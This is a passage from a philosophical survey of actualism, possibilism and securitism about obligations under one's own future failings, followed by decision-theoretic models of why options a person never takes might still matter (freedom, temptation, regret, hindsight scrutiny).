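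Doubt about the forecast does not help as much with Timmerman and Swenson's other example. Tammy, who likes torturing animals, has caught a stray cat. She could let it go and never hurt an animal again. But if she let it go, she would later recapture it and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. Actualists must say that she ought to torture it now. Five minutes of torture is better for the cat than ten, but it is hard to accept that Tammy could have a duty to be cruel when she is able to avoid cruelty altogether.

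An actualist can reply that Tammy should permanently change her mind now if she can. *Portmore on Possibilism* makes this argument about a similar character, saying that actualism requires a person to rid himself of a vice if he can do so without a comparable sacrifice. But this reply doesn't help if no decision Tammy could make today would stop her later.

Timmerman and Swenson think actualists can solve the problem of blame without abandoning their view of obligation. Philosophers have already challenged the principle about blamelessness by arguing that blame can trace back to earlier bad choices. If that is right, Gabi might deserve blame for the choices that made her so selfish, even if buying the tablet today is permissible. Likewise, Procrastinate could deserve blame for having become so unreliable and still be right to decline. The complaint about letting people off the hook would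 then concern what we should think of Procrastinate and would give her no reason to accept.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Timmerman and Swenson's example of Andy, an apathetic man who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. Reading and then giving would be as good as playing and then giving, and no other option would be better. Possibilists therefore permit him to play, because he could still give tomorrow, while actualists require him to read, because otherwise he won't give.

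Andy can give after an evening of either reading or playing, but he will do so only if he reads. If reading were even slightly worse for him than playing and had no other benefit, possibilists would say that he ought to play. They think people should make sacrifices to keep a good option open, but not to make themselves more likely to take it.

### Obligations that conflict

The simple definition of actualism also gives Procrastinate obligations she cannot jointly meet when we apply it to courses of action as well as single acts. Declining today would turn out better than accepting, so she ought to decline. But accepting and then reviewing would turn out best of all the courses she can follow over the coming weeks, so she also ought to accept and review.

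Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, hold that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that she ought to accept and write the review. They insist that an ethical theory must not make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought, but they think theirs passes this test. Procrastinate ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she accepted. If she did accept and write it, she would have had no obligation to decline, and she would have met every obligation she had. However, they have to say that Procrastinate ought to accept and review but that it is not the case that she ought to accept.

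Another blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), points out that this defence fails if her failure is only very likely. Give her one chance in ten of writing the review. Accepting then has an expected value of 1, so she ought to decline. If she accepts and, against the odds, writes the review, it remains true that her chance was one in ten when she accepted. She has met one obligation by violating the other. The post's solution is to say that only single acts can be obligatory. Procrastinate ought to decline, and it would merely be a happy result if she accepted and then came through. (Most of the literature assumes that there is a definite fact about what she would freely do. *Probabilism* (2023) challenges this assumption and offers a solution on which the future is open.)

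Goldman had already noticed the conflict in 1976 and proposed a repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Under her revised principle, a person ought to perform whichever immediately available act would lead to the best results, then whichever of the acts that could come next would do so, and so on. Procrastinate can immediately accept, which is worth 0, or decline, which is worth 6. She ought to decline and then do whatever would be best after that. She has no obligation today to write the review, because writing it isn't one of the acts that could come after declining, and so her obligations no longer conflict.

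If she accepts anyway, the procedure starts again from her new position, and she then ought to write the review. Goldman's actualist can therefore agree that the option is good and that Procrastinate would be wrong not to use it once she has it, and deny only that this gives her a duty to create it.

The repair makes it even easier to escape a duty, however, since Procrastinate now has no obligation today that involves the review at all. Immerman, in *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, identifies three principles that all seem true but give conflicting answers in her case:

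- The mere fact that someone will not fulfil an obligation does not free her from it.
- If one act would have worse consequences than another, she ought not to do it.
- If she ought to do something, she ought to take the necessary means to it.

Possibilists reject the principle about consequences. Goldman's repaired actualism conflicts with the principle about unfulfilled obligations, and Jackson and Pargetter's version conflicts with the principle about means. Immerman would revise the principle about consequences so that it compares the best way of doing one thing with the best way of doing another. He imagines a dinner guest who could ask politely for the peas, reach across the table for them, or ask rudely, which would be the worst option. If the guest asked, he would ask rudely, though he could easily be polite. Immerman thinks the guest should ask, and should do so politely.

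The guest can choose his manner at the moment he speaks, so it would be strange for him to treat his own rudeness as a fixed fact. Goldman reached a similar conclusion in 1978 with the case of a driver in a tunnel. Jones is behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes, which is illegal and will disrupt traffic. She will not accelerate, whether or not she changes lanes. It would be best to do neither. But given that she will change lanes, she ought to accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she ought to stay in her lane. If she did both, she would drive into the back of the truck.

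Goldman therefore revised her view again. She now compared complete ways of acting at a moment, such as staying in lane without accelerating, and she counted a longer course as open to a person only when the person would carry it out if she now wanted to. On this test, a prediction that Procrastinate won't write the review doesn't by itself excuse her from accepting. She ought to accept if she would write it provided that she wanted to today, and decline if she would put it off whatever she wanted today.

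## Which future acts are under the agent's control now

Goldman's revised test replaced the step-by-step account of ability that she had illustrated with the can of Coke. Procrastinate can write the review in the step-by-step sense, because she can accept today and will be able to write it once she has accepted. On the newer account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Procrastinate is able now to write the review next week if and only if she would write it then if she now wanted to.

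The two accounts disagree when present wishes have no effect on later conduct. Someone goes to bed determined to run at six, but when the alarm rings she turns it off and goes back to sleep, as she always does. She was able to run in the step-by-step sense, since nothing stopped her from getting up. On the newer account, she was not able to the night before, because she wanted to run then and still didn't.

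Goldman changed accounts because she thought it pointless for a moral principle to assess courses of action that no present wish of the agent's would bring about. On her view, the agent could make no practical use of an instruction to follow one. A possibilist can answer that Procrastinate could follow the instruction in stages, by accepting today and writing when the time comes. But if she accepts and then does not write, she will have followed only the first part of the instruction, which does harm without the second.

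### Two versions of the review case

In the usual story, Procrastinate would not write the review if she accepted. The story leaves open whether anything she could decide today would change that.

Suppose first that a plan would work. If she made a firm plan today to accept, keep Thursday free and write the review then, she would carry it out. But she is not going to make one. If she accepts, she will do it vaguely, to end the conversation, and the review will never get written. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a nastier case with the same structure, in which she would accept with the intention of breaking her promise and harming the student.)

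Suppose instead that no plan would work. However sincerely she resolves today to write on Thursday, she will do something else. She could still write on Thursday if she chose to then, but no choice she makes today will lead her to do so.

In both versions, she would not review if she accepted, and she correctly predicts this. Accepting has a best-use value of 10 and a predicted-use value of 0 in both. But if a plan would work, the prediction is true only because she is going to accept without making one, and whether she makes one is up to her today.

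### What present intentions would secure

Securitism is the view that a future act counts as a present option only if the agent's present intentions would secure it. Douglas Portmore named it and developed its best-known form in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). A securitist ranks the complete courses of action that the agent could secure by what she intends now. The agent ought to follow the best of these, and she ought to do each act in it because it belongs to that course.

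If a plan would work, Procrastinate can secure accepting and reviewing (10), accepting and not reviewing (0), or declining (6), and she ought to accept and adopt the plan. If no plan would work, she cannot secure the outcome worth 10, and she ought to decline. The securitist in effect gives the menu a third value, that of the best use the agent could secure today. This value is never higher than the best-use value. It is also normally at least as high as the predicted-use value, because what she will in fact do follows from something she can intend now.

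Securitists need to rank complete courses of action. If they asked only whether accepting would turn out well, the answer would be no in both versions, because Procrastinate would accept without a plan. Asking about decisions instead of outward acts would not help, because if she decided to accept, she would decide to accept and not write. Asking either question repeats the mistake of the driver in the tunnel, who treats one half of what she is about to do as fixed while she deliberates about the other half. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, point out that everyone in the debate already accepts a similar restriction, since nobody thinks that being just about to do something helps to make it what a person ought to do. If Procrastinate may not treat today's answer as settled while she is choosing it, she may not treat today's plan that way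 either.

Some philosophers object to Goldman's test on the ground that people have no direct control over what they want. Portmore therefore holds that an agent can secure a future act only if she is capable of having the necessary intentions and attitudes, and may permissibly have those attitudes. In his example, Doug will eat pizza at six unless, at two, he forms the irrational belief that his life depends on eating a healthy meal. Since no permissible state of mind at two would get him to eat the healthy meal, he has no obligation at two to eat it at six.

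An agent can also secure a later act by intending something else that will lead to it. A new doctoral student cannot yet intend to write about an idea she has never come across, but she may still secure her doctorate by intending things that will lead to it. Likewise, Procrastinate cannot plan her comments on a paper she hasn't read. But if she always gets her work done in the library, a plan to spend Thursday there might secure the review even though a plan to write it at home would not. So she needs to consider indirect plans like this one before she concludes that no plan would work.

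### Four verdicts

| View | If a plan would work | If no plan would work |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Accept | Decline |
| Timmerman and Cohen's hybrid view | Accept | Decline as a guide to action, though she also has an obligation to accept and review |

Possibilists give the same answer in both columns because Procrastinate has the step-by-step ability to review in either case. Simple actualists also don't change their answer between columns, because they consider only what would happen if she accepted. Only the other two views make the answer depend on whether she could do something today to prevent her later failure.

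Securitism seems clearly better than simple actualism if a plan would work. It is absurd for someone to decline an option on the ground that she won't make a plan, when she could make it now. But if no plan would work, securitism faces the same objection as actualism, that it lets people escape their duties by being unreliable. Timmerman and Cohen press this objection in *Moral Obligations* with a harsher version of the story of Gabi, who will spend her money on herself tomorrow instead of saving three lives, whatever she intends today. In this version, the three people will die painlessly if she spends the money on herself today and in agony if she does so tomorrow. A securitist then has to say that she not only may spend it on herself today but ought to.

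Timmerman and Cohen respond by separating two senses of "ought". In the sense meant to guide action, a person ought to follow the best course under her *intentional control*, meaning the best she could bring about through intentions she can form now. This minimises her wrongdoing, given what she is like. The other sense covers what she can be criticised for not doing. If no plan would work, Procrastinate ought to decline in the sense that guides action, but she still has an obligation to accept and review, and may deserve blame for failing to meet it. If a plan would work, she ought to accept and review in both senses.

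Timmerman and Cohen offer two accounts of this further obligation. On the first, it is what would guide her action now if she had always done what she ought to have done in the action-guiding sense. This supposes that she has her actual skills but the character she would have developed by behaving well. On the second, it is the possibilist's obligation, and the action-guiding "ought" refers to what she has most practical reason to do, not to an obligation.

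The accounts differ about an agent with no past. A professor who came into existence as an adult with all of Procrastinate's vices would never have neglected an obligation. She would therefore have no obligation to accept and review on the account based on her history, but on the possibilist account she would have one from her first moment.

The hybrid view agrees with securitism about paying to keep an option open, because its action-guiding "ought" covers only what the agent can secure. Its advantage over the possibilist's pair of conditional and unconditional obligations is that it makes clear which "ought" she should act on. Its drawback is that it gives her an obligation she should not try to meet, at least for now. Such an obligation is easier to accept if one thinks of it as a basis for blame.

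### Obligations that do not last

Securitism also faces what Jacob Ross named the nonratifiability problem. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate it with Alice, who must decide whether to accept an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. Going and staying sober would be worth 20, but if she went she would drink, whatever she decides now, and that would be worth −20. If she declined, she could spend the evening on research, worth 15, but she would play video games instead, worth 5, whatever she intends now.

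The best course she can secure includes declining and then playing video games, so according to securitists she is now obligated to play them. But once she is home and about to choose, research will be under her control, and she will be obligated to do that instead. Her obligation to play games is certain to lapse before she can fulfil it, even if she does nothing wrong in the meantime.

Ross proposed instead that a person ought at every time to do the best she can then, holding fixed only what is not up to her at that time. Cohen and Timmerman argue that his theory does not escape the problem. A securitist can defend the original view by saying that an agent should plan around a future she cannot secure, just as she would plan around somebody else's.

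That defence is plausible for today's decision, but it doesn't require Alice to have an obligation to play games. A sophisticated planner would predict the games, value the free evening at 5, and decline because 5 is more than −20, without having to claim that she ought to play them. The difficulty therefore concerns how securitists assign obligations to later acts, and it doesn't change the value of the free evening.

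### Carrying out a plan because one adopted it

So far we have treated it as a brute fact about Procrastinate whether a plan would work. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), thought it depends partly on rationality. They argued that a rational agent can be a resolute planner, who adopts a plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise choose differently later. Unlike precommitment, resolute planning leaves the tempting options on the menu. If she can count on herself to carry out her plan, she can predict that she will choose the option she plans to choose, and the predicted-use value of the menu rises to its best-use value.

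The film coupon example shows what she stands to gain. The sophisticated planner sees a film worth 3 on the first Saturday, while a resolute planner with the same preferences waits until the fourth and sees the one worth 13.

Critics object that the later self has no reason to comply. On the third Saturday, the great film is worth 8 to her and the prospect of the last one only 6.5, so by her present standards she should go. Her plan has already led her to skip the first two films, and nothing she does now can undo that. The mere fact that she once planned to wait does not seem to be a reason for waiting, or people could give themselves reasons to do anything by planning to do it. But if a rational person would go on the third Saturday, she can foresee this on the first, and she is back in the sophisticated planner's position.

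McClennen replies that the objection assumes what he denies, that a rational person must choose at each fork as if her decision problem began there. Someone who chooses that way does worse, by her own standards, than a resolute planner. Gauthier's version adds a limit, which is that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. On the third Saturday, waiting is worth 6.5 to the filmgoer. Without the plan she would have spent her coupon on the mediocre film two weeks earlier, so she has reason to keep to the plan. The limit also answers the worry about creating reasons at will, because a foolish plan would not meet it.

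The critic can still object that, on the third Saturday, it would be better still to have adopted the plan and drop it now. McClennen and Gauthier can reply that a person disposed to drop the plan would have foreseen this and never waited. That is a good argument for being resolute if one can, but it is less convincing as an argument that someone who reaches the third Saturday and finds that she would rather go makes a mistake by going.

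The reply works best when the later self would still rather have had the plan than not, as the filmgoer would. It is weaker if the agent's values have changed. Goldman's radical might take the university post with a firm plan to keep protesting, but the conservative he turns into may think himself worse off for carrying out the plan than if he had never made it. In that case, Gauthier's condition gives him no reason to protest. The weak-willed Procrastinate has a different problem. On Thursday she will still believe that she ought to write the review, so she does not need another reason, but she cannot rely on herself to act on the one she has.

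The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this dispute to the one between actualists and possibilists about prudence. But a defender of resolute choice need not be a possibilist. He can agree that Procrastinate should decline if no plan would work, since she would be wrong to count on a resolve she doesn't have. He claims that rational people are in that position less often than sophisticated planners suppose.

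### Chances in place of "would"

*Probabilism* rejects the usual assumption that there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would freely do. According to the article, acting freely means settling a question that was open until then. If it were already true today that she would not write on Thursday, she would have nothing left to settle on Thursday, and her failure to write would not be free. Today, it can be true only that she has some objective chance of writing, strictly between 0 and 1. This view requires that the past and the laws of nature do not determine what people do, and that the future does not yet exist. Many philosophers reject one or both of these claims.

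A probabilist holds that an agent ought to take whichever first step has the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its chance and adding the products. The article's example is Stella, a doctor who can give a patient a first injection and later a second. Both together would cure him, which is worth 10, but the first alone would kill him, which is worth −10,000. If she gives the first, there is a 0.1 chance that she will give the second, so starting has an expected value of −8,999. She ought not to start if the patient would otherwise stay ill, which is worth 0, but she ought to start if he would otherwise die of his illness, which is worth −9,999.

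Suppose, then, that Procrastinate has a chance of 0.4 of writing the review if she accepts. What accepting is worth now depends on what happens to the student if she fails:

| Value if she accepts and does not review | Expected value of accepting | Gain over declining (6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the student gets no offer) | 4 | −2 |
| 5 (a second reader steps in late) | 7 | 1 |
| 6 (a second reader steps in at no cost) | 7.6 | 1.6 |

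In the original case she ought to decline, and she would be right to give up anything less than 2 to avoid accepting. But if there is a second reader and using one leaves the student no worse off, she should be willing to give up anything less than 1.6 to keep the option to review, even though she probably won't take it.

*Probabilism* uses the chance that Procrastinate will write given what she decides today, and ignores how likely she is to make each decision. So if a firm plan would give her a 0.9 chance of writing, accepting with the plan is worth 9 in the original case, and she ought to do that even if she is very unlikely to. Probabilists and securitists therefore agree that she cannot excuse herself by predicting that she won't make a plan.

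In the other version of the case, it is certain that she would not write, whatever she decided today. A probabilist concludes that she would not be free to write on Thursday. Since "ought" implies "can", she then has no obligation to accept and review, so she cannot be accused of escaping a duty she could fulfil.

But the complaint applies again if she has any chance of writing. Suppose one professor's bad habits have reduced her chance of writing the review to 0.4, while a more diligent colleague has a chance of 0.7. Both are free to write it. In the original case, accepting is worth 4 for the professor and 7 for her colleague, so the professor ought to decline and her colleague ought to accept.

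## How an option can matter without ever being taken

If a second reader will step in when Procrastinate sends nothing, her option to review changes nothing for anyone and adds nothing to the predicted-use value of her menu. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that economists generally treat a consumer's opportunities in the same way. The consumer's budget set contains every bundle of goods she can afford. According to standard theory, she would be exactly as well off if every bundle except the one she buys became unavailable.

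Someone who says that an untaken option matters might mean that this way of valuing menus is wrong, or only that we have left something out of the outcome. A person who eats a salad while craving the hamburger she could have ordered has a worse lunch than someone who eats the same salad in peace. The description "she eats the salad" leaves out the craving, but we can include it by valuing the menu and the choice together. Let *w*(*M*, *x*) be the value, by the agent's present standards, of choosing *x* from menu *M*. The predicted-use value of *M* is then *w*(*M*, *c*(*M*)) instead of *u*(*c*(*M*)). This value still depends on what the agent predicts she will choose, so the change concedes nothing to possibilism.

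### Freedom for its own sake

Freedom of choice is useful because it lets people get what they want, but it may also be valuable in itself. According to Sen, Milton Friedman defended freedom mainly because it is productive, while James Buchanan and Karl Marx both valued it for its own sake. On Friedman's defence, an option that nobody takes and that affects nothing else has no value.

Sen also argues that someone can lose freedom when her options shrink, even if she would have chosen the same thing anyway. If every shop in town closes except the one where she buys her bread, she is less free, whether or not she is also worse off.

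To say how much freedom an untaken option adds, we need a way of comparing menus. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

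Together these imply that we should measure freedom by counting options. Since {*a*} and {*b*} tie, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} must also tie. Swapping one option at a time shows that all menus of the same size tie. Since {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} must offer more than {*a*, *c*}, and so on for larger menus. Pattanaik and Xu saw this as closer to an impossibility result than to a recommendation. If we count options, Procrastinate gains as much freedom from being able to post the student a blank sheet of paper as from being able to write the review.

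Many people think that trivial options add nothing of value. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of a person who can have a good car and is then also offered a similar one with a defective gearbox. Thomas Hurka disagrees, because he thinks that having an effect on the world is valuable in itself and that someone who picks the best of ten options has also turned down nine. Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose boss offers her any pay cut she likes. She now has many more offers to refuse, but it is hard to believe that this improves her life.

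Sen objected to treating all menus of one option alike. Suppose you would choose to spend Sunday reading *Cymbeline*. You would be less free if somebody ordered you to read it, but Sen thinks it absurd to say you would be as unfree as if they ordered you to read a book you would never have picked. Gustafsson replies that Sen must be talking about the freedom to live as one would choose, since neither order leaves you any freedom of choice.

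Counting only worthwhile options still leaves difficulties. Gustafsson compares buying insurance, going without it and getting it free. Reasonable people can disagree about whether insurance is worth the price, so a choice between buying it and going without should offer more valuable freedom than having to buy it. Adding free insurance to that choice should not make the freedom less valuable. But anyone who could get insurance free would have no use for the other two options, so all three together should offer no more valuable freedom than free insurance alone. It follows that having to take free insurance offers more valuable freedom than having to buy it, although neither situation offers any choice.

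Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value of its own. One could object that adding the free insurance does reduce valuable freedom, because it leaves nothing for reasonable people to disagree about. He replies that the free insurance might be only slightly better than whichever other option a person prefers. Having it available would still surely be better overall, he argues, and such a small gain could not make up for a serious loss of freedom. This is a good reply, but someone who cares most about making significant choices might deny that having the extra option is better overall.

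Gustafsson's conditions also imply, surprisingly, that Procrastinate's option to review adds no valuable freedom if any rational person would prefer reviewing to not reviewing. In that case, being able to do either offers no more valuable freedom than having to review, which offers no more than having to decline. Freedom is a more plausible reason for keeping an option when a reasonable person might or might not take it. Someone who will never emigrate, for example, may still care about being allowed to.

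If freedom is valuable in itself, then *u*(*c*(*M*)) is wrong, because two menus can differ in value even when the agent's choice and everything else are the same. We could still include her freedom in *w*(*M*, *x*), but we would be adding only the fact that she had the option, not an effect of having it. Of the reasons considered here, this is the clearest challenge to the predicted-use value. Actualists can still accept this reason, since they can count being free among the good results of keeping an option.

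### How other people respond

An option can also affect how other people treat the person who has it. Suppose an employee earns 60 and a rival firm offers her a job that pays 70. She tells her employer, who raises her pay to 70, and she stays. She never takes the other job, but she earns 10 more because she had the offer.

If she would have left without the raise, we can explain it by working backwards. Her employer foresees that she would leave at the last fork if she were still earning 60, so it pays her more. The other job has the same role as the good film in the coupon example, which the sophisticated filmgoer never sees but would have seen if she had waited.

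Now suppose she would never leave, because her children are happy at school and the new job is in another city. She would stay for 60. If her employer knows this too, the offer gains her nothing. But if he thinks she might go, he may still give her the raise. An option she would never take can therefore help her in negotiation only if somebody else is unsure whether she would take it. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will believe she might go, the offer is worth 5 to her on average, and it would be worth spending up to that much on trips to interviews.

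The predicted-use value already includes this. The offer gives her two new options, the other job and her old job at higher pay, and she takes the second. It would be a mistake to compare her menus as if they differed only in the job she turned down.

Other people's responses can also make an untaken option harmful. Her employer might stop training her because he expects her to leave. The student in the original review case also loses by counting on an option that Procrastinate won't take, and would have been better off knowing her habits.

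### The effort of resisting

An untaken option can matter because it is hard to turn down. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants to eat a vegetarian dish, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She could go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that serves both and resist the hamburger.

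They value her menu by

*U*(*M*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* each range over everything in *M*. Here *u* is the value she would give an option if it were the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. If she chooses *x* and the most tempting option is *y*, the effort of resisting costs her *v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*).

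| Meal | *u* | *v* | *u* + *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Hamburger | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With these figures, she orders the vegetarian dish even if the restaurant serves both. But lunch there is worth only 11 − 5 = 6 to her, compared with 11 − 1 = 10 at the vegetarian restaurant. The hamburger lowers the value of her lunch by 4 although she doesn't eat it, so she should be willing to give up anything worth less than 4 to keep it off the menu. If her craving were stronger and the hamburger had a *v* of 8, its total would be 12 and she would eat it. Lunch would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, which is the value of the hamburger.

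The sophisticated planner is a limiting case of this model. If resisting is so hard that a person always takes the most tempting option, she values the menu by the *u* of that option, which is the menu's predicted-use value. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's 2005 axiom, a combined menu is exactly as good as one of its parts, but this earlier model requires only that it be no better than the better part and no worse than the worse one. For example, the restaurant that serves both meals has a value of 6, strictly between the other two possibilities at 10 and 4.

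Gul and Pesendorfer show that a person exercises self-control at a menu exactly when she would prefer some smaller menu from which she would make the same choices. Such a preference is inconsistent with *u*(*c*(*M*)). But they also describe her as having preferences over pairs of a menu and the option she chooses from it. The pair "vegetarian dish, with a hamburger available" can be worse than "vegetarian dish, with nothing else available". This is the same idea as *w*(*M*, *x*), and it is natural here because the effort of resisting is part of what happens to her. Her preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, unlike those of Strotz's consumer.

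The formula counts only the most tempting option, so adding a less tempting dessert to the menu would make no difference. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that a longer list of temptations might be harder to resist, although their assumptions exclude this. In *Uphill Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2009) model resistance as getting harder the more of it a person needs. An option she doesn't take can then change which of the others she chooses. She might eat salad when the only alternative is a cheese sandwich, but choose the sandwich when there is also a hamburger, because holding out for the salad has become too hard. If so, her later choice does not follow a fixed ranking, and she has to predict it separately for each menu.

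In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an option that a person does not take can never make her menu better. Temptation can therefore give her a reason to remove an option she won't take, but not to keep it.

### Regret over plans she could not follow

A person may also compare what she got with what she could have had. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, study how this comparison affects someone who does not know how likely each state of the world is. She works out how far each course of action would fall short of the best one on the menu in each state, then chooses the course whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

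In their example, a student has an exam in two days that may be hard or easy. Studying on both days is worthwhile only if the exam is hard, and the same is true of studying rather than playing on the second day. The figures below fit their conditions.

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Play both days | 2 | 9 | 10 |

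The best she could do is 12 if the exam is hard and 9 if it is easy. Playing and then studying has the smallest largest-possible regret, so she plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she compares only the two plans still open to her, the best result is now 5 if the exam is hard and 9 if it is easy. Her largest possible regret is then 4 if she studies and 3 if she plays, so she plays again. But if she still compares herself with someone who studied on both days, her largest possible regret is 7 if she studies and 10 if she plays, as before, so she studies.

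So an option that she can no longer take makes her carry out her plan. Halpern and Leung prove the general result that someone who keeps all her original plans in the comparison, and learns nothing new about the world, never goes back on a plan in this way, though she may if she learns something in the meantime. They acknowledge the objection that it is irrational to care about lost opportunities, but they think people often do care about them, for instance when judging a job against the career they might have had.

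Suppose the student is a sophisticated planner who expects to ignore lost opportunities tomorrow. She can then work out today that she would not study after a day of play, so she could not rely on herself to carry out the plan "play, then study". Should that plan still count when she calculates her regret today?

Halpern and Leung leave open whether a planner should include plans she can't carry out when she calculates regret. They note that Takashi Hayashi's model of sophisticated planners excludes such plans, and that ignoring them can make a complicated decision easier. A planner who includes them knows that her preferences will change, but still regrets being unable to hold herself to the plan. Including such a plan affects the calculation only if it would be the best one in some state. In the exam example, "play, then study" isn't the best plan in either state, so her largest regrets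 from the other two plans are 9 and 10 whether she includes it or not, and she studies on both days.

Accepting and reviewing is a plan of this kind if no resolution Procrastinate makes today would get her to write. If she counts the plan, her regret is 4 for declining and 10 for accepting. If she leaves it out, her regret is 0 for declining and 6 for accepting. She should decline in both cases, because counting the plan adds 4 to both figures. When there are several possible states, counting the plan can add different amounts to the two figures and change her decision.

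If regret is a painful feeling, it belongs in the description of the outcome, just as effort does. But a person can follow this rule without expecting to feel anything. She then judges each option by how far it falls short of the best alternative, so its value depends on what else is on the menu. This conflicts with *u*(*c*(*M*)), which values each option independently of the others, and nothing left out of the description of the outcome explains the conflict. The case for the rule then depends on whether it is a sensible way to choose when one cannot assign probabilities.

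### Being judged in hindsight

People who decide on behalf of others often have to explain afterwards why they did not do better. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, model someone who expects this when she chooses a menu. She will receive some private information, pick an option and then find out the true state of the world. An evaluator, or her own conscience, will compare her result with the best that the menu could have given her in that state. She values the menu at

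*V*(*M*) = (1 + *K*) *I*(*M*) − *K* *H*(*M*).

*I*(*M*) is a predicted-use value: the average value of what she will choose given her information. *H*(*M*) is the best-use value for someone with perfect information: the average value she would get if she knew the state before choosing. *K*, which is zero or more, measures how severe the scrutiny is. For a given *I*(*M*), the menu is worth less to her when *H*(*M*) is higher.

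Cheung and Wang illustrate this with a physician whose patients are equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. A test is equally likely to give a favourable report, which raises the probability of type 1 to 0.6, or an unfavourable report, which lowers it to 0.4.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Without the experimental treatment, she uses the established one after a favourable report and the standard one otherwise. This gives an average of 6, whereas perfect information would give 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2*K*. If the experimental treatment is available, she uses it after a favourable report, and the average rises to 6.5. But the average with perfect information rises to 10, so the menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5*K*. She would rather not have the experimental treatment available if *K* is above one third, even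 though it would help her patients.

The same formula applies to a treatment she would never use. Suppose the experimental treatment is riskier and worth −10 for type 2. After a favourable report it is worth 4.4 on average, compared with 6.4 for the established treatment, and it is worth even less after an unfavourable one. So she never uses it, and her patients get the same care whether or not it is available. But whenever a patient turns out to be of type 1, someone can ask why she did not use it. *I*(*M*) stays at 6 and *H*(*M*) rises to 10, so adding the treatment lowers the value of her menu from 6 − 2*K* to 6 − 4*K*.

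An untaken option does this kind of harm only if it would have been better than everything else on the menu in some state. The central axiom of Cheung and Wang's theory, which they call conservatism, says that adding any other option never makes the menu worse. Scrutiny does not change what the physician chooses from a given menu, because *K* *H*(*M*) is the same whichever treatment she picks. The exam student's choice did depend on what she compared it with, because she looked only at the worst case, whereas the physician weighs the states by their probabilities.

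Another of their examples shows that the harm can depend on what other people know. A manager can stick to an old project worth 4, or also consider a new one worth either 8 or 0. Considering both is worth 5 − *K* to her if the company records every project she considers, and 5 − *K*/2 if it records the new one only when she carries it out. If *K* is between 1 and 2, she will consider the new project only if she can keep it off the record when she rejects it.

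Evidence for the theory is indirect. Cheung and Wang cite Frakes and Gruber's finding that doctors in the US military health system did about 22 per cent less diagnostic testing for patients who could not sue them. This fits the model, in which more scrutiny gives a doctor more reason to gather information, but Cheung and Wang do not claim that the model is the only explanation. The finding also does not show that doctors avoid having treatments available because they fear questions later.

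Blame, lost promotions and self-reproach happen to the person who made the choice, so *w*(*M*, *x*) can include them. Scrutiny by others is another case of people treating someone differently because of an option she did not take.

### When an untaken option is worthless

An option that a person will not take makes her menu no better or worse if it doesn't change her other choices or anyone's conduct, it causes her no effort, regret or blame, and the mere freedom to take it has no value. This claim is narrower than the claim that untaken options are worthless. Someone who still rejects it must appeal to something like Woodard's p-reasons, which depend on how the agent could best act later.

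We can value a pay rise or a struggle with temptation without asking how good it would have been to take the option. The job offer was worth 10 to the employee because of what her employer believed, and it would have been worth just as much if she had hated the other job. Scrutiny does depend on how good the untaken option would have been, but in that case a better option makes the menu worse. These effects differ from "and she could have written the review", which a possibilist might want to add to the outcome and value at 10. If we could put whatever we liked into *w*(*M*, *x*), including that, the two valuations would never differ.

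Of these effects, temptation and blame count only against keeping an option that a person will not take. Regret usually counts against it too, although it can help her stick to a plan, as it did for the student who remembered that she could have studied on both days. The main reasons to give something up for such an option are therefore the value of freedom itself and the way other people may treat her if she has it. In the original review case, these would have to be worth more than 6 to justify accepting, and the student would still be left without an offer.

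## Keeping options open against binding oneself

A filmgoer who bound herself to the last of the four films would give up nothing of value, because she knows it is the best. People deciding what to do months ahead seldom know that much. Strotz found precommitment in Christmas savings clubs, insurance policies and joining the army, and he thought the real puzzle was why people do not use it more. His explanation was that people are uncertain about the future, which also makes them pay for a wider range of later choices. He called the wish for choice "of overwhelming importance", but he left uncertainty out of his model, so he could not say when that wish should outweigh the wish to be bound.

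### Tastes one cannot yet predict

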